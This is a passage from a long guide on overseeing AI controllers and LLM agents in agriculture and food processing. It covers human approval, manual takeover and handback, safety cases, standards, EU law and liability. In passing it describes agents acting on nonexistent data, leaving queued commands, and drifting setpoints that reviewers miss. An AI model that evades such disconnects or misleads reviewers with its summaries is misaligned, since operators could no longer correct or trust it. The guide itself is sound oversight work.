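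Approval also works poorly against slow failures, because each small change looks reasonable on its own. A reviewer would notice the drift only if the screen showed the total change from the value a person originally chose. Approval helps even less when the reviewer sees only the agent's own summary.

Human review works better for rare decisions, such as a new feeding recipe, if the reviewer can see independent data. Michael Hoffman, who wrote a 2026 survey report on AI threats for the SANS Institute, an American cyber-security training organisation, recommends a similar division. He wants software to reject values outside equipment limits and cap how fast values change, and a person to approve changes that affect safety, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026).

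An owner can test whether human approval works by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that the software will block even if someone approves it. If staff catch only 7 out of 20 of these wrong proposals, the owner shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. Airport security tests its staff in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

### Forty-eight hours by hand

In November 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an American industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The coalition cited a SANS survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (reported in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

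The figure comes from the institute's annual industrial security survey of 696 respondents, which Christopher (2026) presented as *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026), the question was whether critical processes could keep producing safely for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent didn't know.

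Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) calls them IT and security professionals. The second description fits the previous year's survey better. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that the most common job titles in that survey were all in security, and that farming was not among the four largest sectors. Some of the 40 per cent may not have known what their colleagues on the plant floor can do. The newer survey also asked about losing a whole control system, which is worse than losing an AI supervisor, and its figures cannot be applied directly to farms.

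Still, the uncertainty is itself a problem. In a smaller sample, all the security chiefs were sure that their plants would keep running through a complete failure of office IT, and 62 per cent expected to rely on manual controls for a while. In 2023 the SANS Institute reported that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for reduced or manual running. But a rehearsal may last only an afternoon, so having a plan doesn't show that an organisation could run this way for longer.

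A large grower can't realistically run everything by hand for two days. If 40 greenhouses each need a ten-minute visit every hour, that is 400 minutes of work an hour, which requires seven people on duty day and night. As on a small farm, the practical fallback is conventional control with fixed setpoints, which one or two people can check on their rounds.

### Taking over and handing back

The procedure should fit on one page and hang beside the equipment. It might have seven steps:

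1. **Trigger.** Take over after an agreed number of safety trips, when an important reading has been unknown for too long, when a drift alarm has no harmless explanation, or when the agent acts on data that don't exist. A worker's suspicion that the crop or animals look wrong is also enough.
2. **Decide.** Anyone on duty may take control from the AI at once, without proof and without blame if the alarm turns out to be false. Only one named person may give control back.
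3. **Disconnect.** Turn a switch that blocks the AI's commands. Asking an LLM agent to stop is not enough, because it may have misread the situation or left commands in a queue. Delete any queued commands and scheduled tasks.
4. **Apply the fallback.** Start the conventional controller with the setpoints on the page.
5. **Record the state.** Print from the database the current readings and their reliability, the position of every valve and fan, recent changes, and the season's totals for water and nitrogen.
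6. **Undo the AI's settings.** Compare every setting with the last version a person approved, and decide which to reverse.
7. **Return control.** Wait until someone has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the test that would have caught it.

The disconnection needs testing in advance, because nobody can be sure the switch blocks an AI system's commands without knowing how those commands reach the control system. In Hoffman's survey, 26 per cent of AI systems in operation could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents weren't sure whether another 26 per cent could.

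Fallback setpoints depend on the crop, the season and the age of the animals, so somebody has to update them. These are examples:

| Process | Fallback | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Pig or poultry house | Fans on their own thermostat, with a minimum airflow for the animals' present weight | Temperature on a separate thermometer, at once |
| Heated greenhouse | 18 °C at night, vents open above 25 °C, fixed hours for lamps and CO2 | Heating and vents within the hour, plants in the morning |
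| Drip-irrigated field | 5 mm a day from a timer | Soil sample within two days |
| Milk-powder dryer | Fixed heat and feed rate, with the powder held back | Laboratory moisture test before release |

Undoing an AI agent's settings takes more thought than disconnecting it. Suppose an agent has, over ten weeks, lowered the night temperature from 18 to 16.5 °C, raised the soil water deficit allowed before each watering from 35 to 42 millimetres, and raised a humidity alarm from 90 to 95 per cent. Operators should reset the alarm first, because it affects whether anyone notices the next problem. They can raise the temperature over a few nights, and should replace the field's missing water in several doses so that it doesn't run off. Restoring the settings won't repair damage already done, such as salt in the soil.

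Restoring an old backup can create a new problem, because settings saved in February may be wrong for a July crop and the person who chose them may have left. Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the security company Asimily, told Help Net Security for *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster than it can be replaced* (2026) about industrial plants that had a copy of a controller's settings but nobody who could confirm they were still right. He also warned that a backup nobody has restored to a live controller may behave differently than expected. Each approved setting therefore needs a recorded date and reason, and staff should practise restoring one.

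Before the AI gets full control back, it should go through shadow running and a period with narrow limits again. An LLM agent should also start with a fresh context. If nobody finds the cause, the conventional controller should run the rest of the crop cycle. A week without alarms under the conventional controller is not evidence that the AI is fixed.

### Practice and its price

Staff keep their skills only if they use them. A grower could run each greenhouse on conventional control for one week in every thirteen, with staff choosing the setpoints. If the greenhouses cover a hectare, earn €300,000 a year under conventional control, and earn 3 per cent more with the AI, the manual weeks would reduce earnings by about €690 a year. Four two-hour drills a year for three people at €30 an hour would cost another €720. Together, the manual weeks and drills would cost about a sixth of the €9,000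 that the AI adds.

A quicker exercise is for the grower to write down the setpoints they would choose for the night before looking at the AI's. This takes a few minutes and lets the grower practise the kind of judgement that faded in the airline pilots. It also produces a record of where the grower's setpoints and the AI's differ.

Drills should involve the people who would be on duty in an emergency, including weekend stand-ins. Security leaders in the SANS survey said their exercises required office IT security staff 83 per cent of the time, but plant managers and front-line operators only 58 per cent. In the same survey, 68 per cent said losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or put operations at severe risk. Among organisations that tested their plans every year and fully included plant systems in them, 46 per cent expected to restart their most critical site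 within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. Both figures are self-assessments, and better-run organisations may also test more.

Farmers should test the ventilation in a livestock house in mild weather, not by stopping the fans on a hot day. With someone standing by, the farmer can warm the thermostat's sensor and check that the fans speed up. In a separate test, the farmer can briefly cut the fans' power and check that the vents fall open and the alarm reaches the right phone. The farmer should also time how long the person who gets the alarm takes to arrive, and change the plan if it takes 50 minutes instead of the assumed 40.

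### People drift as well

Human control often isn't the safe choice. The Dutch feed company found wrong alarm settings that people had entered, and the supervisors at Buncefield had got used to filling tanks past their alarms. On a farm, one worker opens the vents a little early, the next copies it, and a year later nobody remembers the original setting. The charts and limits that apply to an AI controller should therefore stay on when people take over.

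Takeovers can also do harm, because a tired person who has just arrived may misread the situation and replace a good setting with a bad one. Whether to take over on an uncertain alarm depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose 30 per cent of alarms are real, ignoring a real one costs €5,000, and an unnecessary switch to the fallback costs €150. If switching prevents the damage, ignoring an alarm costs €1,500 on average and switching costs €105. When the fallback is inexpensive and well tested, taking over can be worthwhile even if the alarm is probably false.

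The result changes if the takeover itself is risky. If an unnecessary switch ruined a €4,000 batch in a dryer, switching would cost €2,800 on average, and getting a second measurement first would be better. In some emergencies, the equipment lacks the capacity to cope, and no operator can fix that by stepping in. During a period of extreme heat in the Netherlands, the ventilation on several poultry farms could not keep up, and 400 chickens died on two of them.

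## Justifying continued operation to owners, auditors and regulators

After a controller's first season, someone has to approve running it for another. The owner of a small farm can simply decide, but a water board, insurer, food-safety auditor or inspector may want reasons. These are usually set out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. British operators of offshore oil platforms have had to produce safety cases since the early 1990s, a reform that followed the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

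A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the AI cannot apply more than 500 millimetres of water in a season". Evidence is something a sceptic can inspect, such as the record of a test in which a technician ordered 600 millimetres and the valve closed at 500. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, a separate controller with its own water meter enforces the limit, so the result holds whatever the AI orders. People often leave out the argument, and without it test certificates support the claim less than they seem to.

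### A short safety case for an irrigation district

Suppose a canal serves 150 farms on 6,000 hectares. Every morning an AI controller decides which farm gates open and for how long, while the water board still sets each farm's yearly allocation. The top claim might read:

*From 1 April to 31 October 2027, version 3.2 of the scheduler can run the canal's gates within the limits in the operating file, without endangering people and without leaving crops, soil or groundwater worse off than the old rotation would.*

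The dates, the version number and the comparison with the old rotation make the claim testable, unlike a claim that "the AI is safe", which is too vague to test.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No schedule can flood a road or a house | A spillway and float switches that the AI cannot reach, and a test in which staff raised the real water level until the gates closed | A test that only moved the switch by hand, or more trips than the case assumed |
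| No field gets far too much or too little water | Water accounts in a separate controller, and a full season of shadow running | Meters that nobody has checked against a reference |
| Salt and groundwater do not get worse | Soil samples, observation wells, and paired blocks on the old rotation | Too few years of samples to show a trend |
| Staff can return every gate to a fixed schedule within six hours | Two unannounced switch-offs, one of them at night, with the times | The people who did it have since left |

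The third sub-claim has the weakest support. Salt usually takes years to affect yield, so one good harvest is almost no evidence for it. The paired blocks don't settle it either, because with six pairs and the variation in the earlier maize example, a difference of less than about 0.4 tonnes per hectare (4 per cent) could be due to chance.

The board can respond with a narrower claim that one season of data can support, such as that this autumn's soil samples are no more than, say, 0.3 dS/m saltier than last autumn's. It can then let the permission lapse on 31 October unless someone renews it with new samples.

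The case for continued operation also needs records of what the AI decided and why. CISA and its partner agencies warn that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, although regulators may require one.

### What functional-safety standards ask

Functional safety standards cover the protective systems that must work when something else has gone wrong. IEC 61508, the general standard, grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). A trip at SIL 1 must fail on fewer than one demand in 10, at SIL 2 on fewer than one in 100, and so on up to SIL 4. Judged by its failure probability alone, the earlier trip, at 0.0025, would fall within SIL 2.

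The numbers cover random failures, such as a relay that wears out. Software, by contrast, makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input. To prevent such mistakes, IEC 61508 requires engineers to specify everything the software must do, design it to match, and test it against every requirement.

IEC 61511 applies these principles to process plants. It calls for safety systems that are separate from the ordinary control system. Unless the ordinary control system itself meets the standard, an analyst may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Good trial results do not exempt an AI controller from this limit.

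ISO 25119, the standard for tractors and other mobile farm machines, bases the required performance level on the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to the danger, and how well an operator could avoid it. With no driver on board, an analyst can assume little ability to avoid the danger. ISO 18497, published in four parts in 2024, covers partly automated and autonomous field machines, including their obstacle protection and operating zones. Neither standard was written for canal gates, greenhouses or milk dryers, and both address injuries rather than gradual loss of yield.

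The main document on AI in this area is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It gives several reasons why learned models fit badly into the older standards:

- Training data take the place of a written specification, so there is no list of required behaviours to test one by one.
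- Engineers can't correct one behaviour separately. Adding frosty nights to the training data may also change what a greenhouse policy does in a heatwave, whereas a programmer can add a frost rule to ordinary code and check that the heat rule is intact.
- The structure of a neural network doesn't mirror the structure of the task, so tests designed around the structure of the code lose much of their value.
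- A model can get worse as conditions move away from its training data, but retraining moves it away from the version that engineers tested.

TR 5469 is a technical report that offers information but sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot be certified against it. The TS 22440 series is meant to go further. Project listings from the German and British standards bodies, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* and BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, describe Part 1 as requirements and Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, had reached a committee draft, and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026. None of the three parts appears to have been published by early October 2026, so auditors still have no finished standard for AI in safety systems.

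### Inside or outside the safety function

A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, as the diversion valve does in a pasteuriser. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how close they are to such a function.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to decide by itself | A camera model that stops a driverless harvester when a person is in the way |
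| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to decide by itself | A model that reports wear in a diversion valve |
| B1 and B2 | A tool that engineers use only while developing the safety system | A model that helps to write the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety system, but with an indirect effect on it | An optimiser that sets the milk temperature and so changes how often the valve diverts |
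| D | Outside, with enough separation to have no effect | An agent that plans milk deliveries on another network |

The scheme combines these levels with three classes of technology. Engineers can build and review Class I systems with the existing standards, and Class II systems with additional methods. Nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report came out. Deep-learning models usually belong in Class II or III, and there is no accepted way to build and review a Class III model at any level from A1 to C. At level D, the existing standards suffice for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning while it runs.

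Most AI controllers on farms and in food plants belong at level C, even if their suppliers describe them as separate from the safety system. As the earlier setpoint example showed, such a controller can multiply the demands on a trip without acting on the trip directly. An owner can move the controller towards level D by fixing a minimum setpoint far enough above the limit that the AI cannot add to those demands.

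Putting AI inside the safety function makes sense where conventional devices can't perform that function. A thermometer or float switch can't recognise a child in standing maize, so the maker of a driverless harvester may have to take the harder route of using AI, and back up the camera with other sensors and a low speed.

### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023). The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, states that the new rules require an outside body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

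The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out in a company blog that the term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that learn in training and then stay fixed. An RL policy with frozen weights would count only under the broader reading. A manufacturer can avoid the question by keeping the learned part out of the safety function.

The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving control to stay within their defined task and movement space, keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, and allow people to correct them at any time. It also requires machinery in general to record changes to its software and to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. The regulation excludes tractors, which have their own law, but covers machinery mounted on them.

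The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy testing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", on which many of these cases depend. AI that serves only to optimise performance, automate work or check quality for non-safety purposes no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most of the Act's duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent duties into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

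The following table is a reading of these texts, which no court appears to have tested yet on farm or food equipment.

| AI system | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Scheduler for one farm's irrigation | Not high-risk, as it only optimises performance |
| Scheduler for a canal that also supplies a town | Possibly high-risk from December 2027, if its failure would endanger people |
| Optimiser for a pasteuriser with a conventional diversion valve | Probably not high-risk, because the valve still protects people if the AI fails |
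| Learned system that stops a harvester for people | Outside assessment from January 2027 if it counts as self-evolving, and AI-specific machinery rules by August 2028 |
| Learned system that protects a retort from overpressure | Probably high-risk from August 2028, because pressure equipment remains directly under the Act |
| AI that runs the fans in a pig house | Probably not high-risk, even though its failure can kill every animal |

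It is uncertain whether irrigation counts as a high-risk use, because Annex III covers safety components in "the supply of water" without saying whether that includes water for crops. Livestock ventilation, as in the pig house, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even though animals are property and the new definition covers parts whose failure endangers property. Slow losses, such as a ruined orchard, fit even less well. A lawyer could argue that the orchard is damaged property, but the exception for performance optimisers that could do harm mentions only health and safety.

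### Who approves a change to a heat process

An American cannery can't let an AI shorten a validated heat process for low-acid food, such as beans or soup, just because the software predicts that the shorter process will kill as many microbes. Federal rules require a process authority, an expert in heat treatment with the facilities to test it, to establish the time and temperature, which the cannery files with the FDA. Before the cannery uses a shorter time, a lower temperature or a recipe that heats differently, the authority must confirm that the new process is adequate. The cannery must report the change to the FDA within 30 days of first use. The FDA keeps the filing on record but doesn't approve the process.

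A hotter or longer treatment needs no such confirmation in advance, so the rules let an optimiser freely change a process only in ways that use more energy. It can still choose among processes the authority has already established, such as a short one for small cans and a longer one for large cans.

Dairies answer to the state regulator for changes to their sealed equipment. For most other foods under FDA rules, a "preventive controls qualified individual", who may be an employee, must carry out or oversee the validation. The plant must reanalyse its food-safety plan at least every three years, and whenever a significant change could create a new hazard or increase an old one. EU hygiene law requires food businesses to review their HACCP procedures after any change to the product or process, but it doesn't require an outside expert to approve the change.

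### Change control

The evidence in a safety case comes from one configuration of the system: a model version, a prompt, and a set of tools, sensors and limits. When any of these changes, somebody has to work out which evidence still holds. If the irrigation district changes its model, the float-switch test is still valid because the switches work the same way whatever the AI orders. But the season of shadow running tested the old model, so its results may not hold for the new one.

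The most awkward changes are those made by the LLM provider, which can update a model without changing its name or alter the software around it. A buyer can ask for a dated version that the provider promises not to change, but providers retire old versions, sometimes within a few months of announcing it, when a crop may still be in the ground. The contract should give the farm enough notice to finish the season or return to conventional control. Running a model on the farm's own computer avoids these problems, and staff can confirm that the file is unchanged by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the original's.

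With a hosted model, the best way to check whether an update has changed the agent's decisions is to replay saved situations. If an update changes the decision in one situation out of ten, a test set of 20 has a 12 per cent chance of missing the change. With 44 situations, the chance falls to 1 per cent. An LLM agent should be run several times on each situation.

| Change | Re-test needed before normal operation | Who signs |
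|---|---|---|
| New model version | Simulator tests, replay, shadow running, then one block within narrow limits | Responsible engineer and agronomist |
| Edited prompt or objective | Old and new text on the same saved situations, then a simulated run of several years | Agronomist, with a second person who didn't write the edit |
| Replaced sensor | Calibration against a reference, check of units and time stamps, new baseline for the drift charts | Technician, and the responsible engineer if the sensor feeds a trip |
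| Provider's silent update | Conventional control at once, then the same tests as for a new model | Anyone on duty may disconnect; only the named person may reconnect |
| Wider operating limit | New hazard analysis, and a trial period with a count of safety trips | Responsible engineer, never the supplier alone |
| New crop or soil type | Simulator tests for that crop, then shadow running for a whole crop | Agronomist |
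| Repair or change to a trip | Test from the real condition at the sensor to the closed valve | Two people, and the state regulator if a US dairy has broken a seal |
| Cooler or shorter process for low-acid canned food | Whatever heat tests the process authority requires | Process authority |

On a small farm one person may hold most of these roles, so the second signature could come from an adviser or a neighbouring grower. After an urgent security fix, the owner can test the controller on the saved situations the same day and keep it within narrow limits until the remaining tests are done.

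If an owner edits an agent's prompt ten times and compares each version only with the one before, every change can look harmless even though the tenth version behaves very differently from the first. The owner should instead compare each new version with the last one that went through the full set of tests.

Changing an AI system can also subject it to new legal duties. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before those duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also describes this exemption. A supplier who replaces the model in 2029 could lose the exemption. It is unclear whether editing a prompt counts as a significant change.

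Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification to equipment in use is "substantial" if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A digital change can qualify, and a business that makes a substantial modification generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A grower should therefore get advice before connecting an LLM agent to a machine that its manufacturer never meant for remote control.

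### Do safety cases give real assurance?

Critics argue that safety cases mostly confirm what their writers already believed. The best-known evidence is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open when it handed over the work.

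Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would have analysts look for ways in which it could be unsafe. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three safety arguments that engineers had written for real systems. They found faulty reasoning in all three, though the sample is small.

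Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was badly made. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep such documents, but to make them shorter, have people who know the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases". Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose a stricter method in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). Whoever writes the case lists reasons to doubt each claim, and confidence grows only as evidence removes those doubts. The last column of the irrigation table is a simple version of this.

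The alternative is a fixed rule. Fixed rules have worked well for pasteurisers, where regulators could write them because the hazard was well understood and a thermometer could detect it. Nobody yet knows enough to write an equivalent rule for a learned irrigation scheduler.

Learned controllers strengthen the critics' argument. They have no written specification to test against, so the author chooses the test situations, the simulator and the comparison, and can usually find a combination in which the controller does well. This is less of a problem for the claims about float switches and takeovers, because a sceptic can repeat those tests in an afternoon. The claims about salt and yield depend on judgement for years, but a neat diagram can make them look as well supported as the others.

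It helps if the owner writes down before the season which results would end the AI's permission to operate. It also helps to pay someone with no stake in the project to look for flaws in the case for continuing it. If that person has found none after a week, the owner should ask what they examined.

### Who pays for a slow loss

The farmer usually pays for a slow loss caused by an AI controller. No reported court judgment seems to cover such a loss, so who pays depends on contracts, insurance policies and older law.

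Software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's liability at about one year's fees. Suppose a grower pays €25 per hectare a year for a controller that reduces the value of a crop worth €2,000 per hectare by 4 per cent each year. After five years the grower has lost €400 per hectare and, under a cap of one year's fees, could recover at most €25 of it.

The grower also has to notice the loss in time to sue. Under the sales law of most American states, a buyer has four years from delivery to sue for breach of warranty, even if nobody could have seen the defect within that time, unless the warranty explicitly covers future performance. In the earlier maize example, a 4 per cent loss was still not quite statistically significant after six seasons.

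European product liability law will cover software, including AI, that comes on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and it does not cover property they use exclusively for professional purposes, such as a commercial crop.

Insurance is also a poor fit. US federal crop insurance covers natural causes such as drought, but excludes the breakdown of irrigation equipment and failures to follow good irrigation practice. Even for an insured cause, a standard individual policy pays only when the yield falls below a guarantee of at most 85 per cent of the farm's own average. A steady loss of 4 per cent never reaches that threshold, and each poor harvest lowers the average used to set the next guarantee. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which writes policy forms for American insurers, has also let insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from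 general liability cover. A supplier of LLM agents may therefore be uninsured against such claims.

The closest precedent may be stray voltage, in which small currents from the electricity supply reach dairy cows and can reduce their milk for years before anyone finds the cause. In *Vogel v. Grant-Lafayette Electric Cooperative* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that stray voltage could be a legal nuisance to a dairy farm. A farmer can test for stray voltage with a meter at the water trough, but proving a similar claim against an AI supplier would take reference plots, laboratory samples, and logs of which model version made each decision.

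A better contract can settle much of this in advance. It could require the blocks the AI manages to be compared with paired reference blocks over three seasons, and make the supplier pay part of any shortfall beyond an agreed margin. It could also require notice of every model change and access to the logs for as long as a claim is possible. In an irrigation district, the board would sign the contract, but the farmers would bear the loss. Farmers at the far end of the canal, who run short first, should have a share in any compensation and a vote on renewing the AI's permission.
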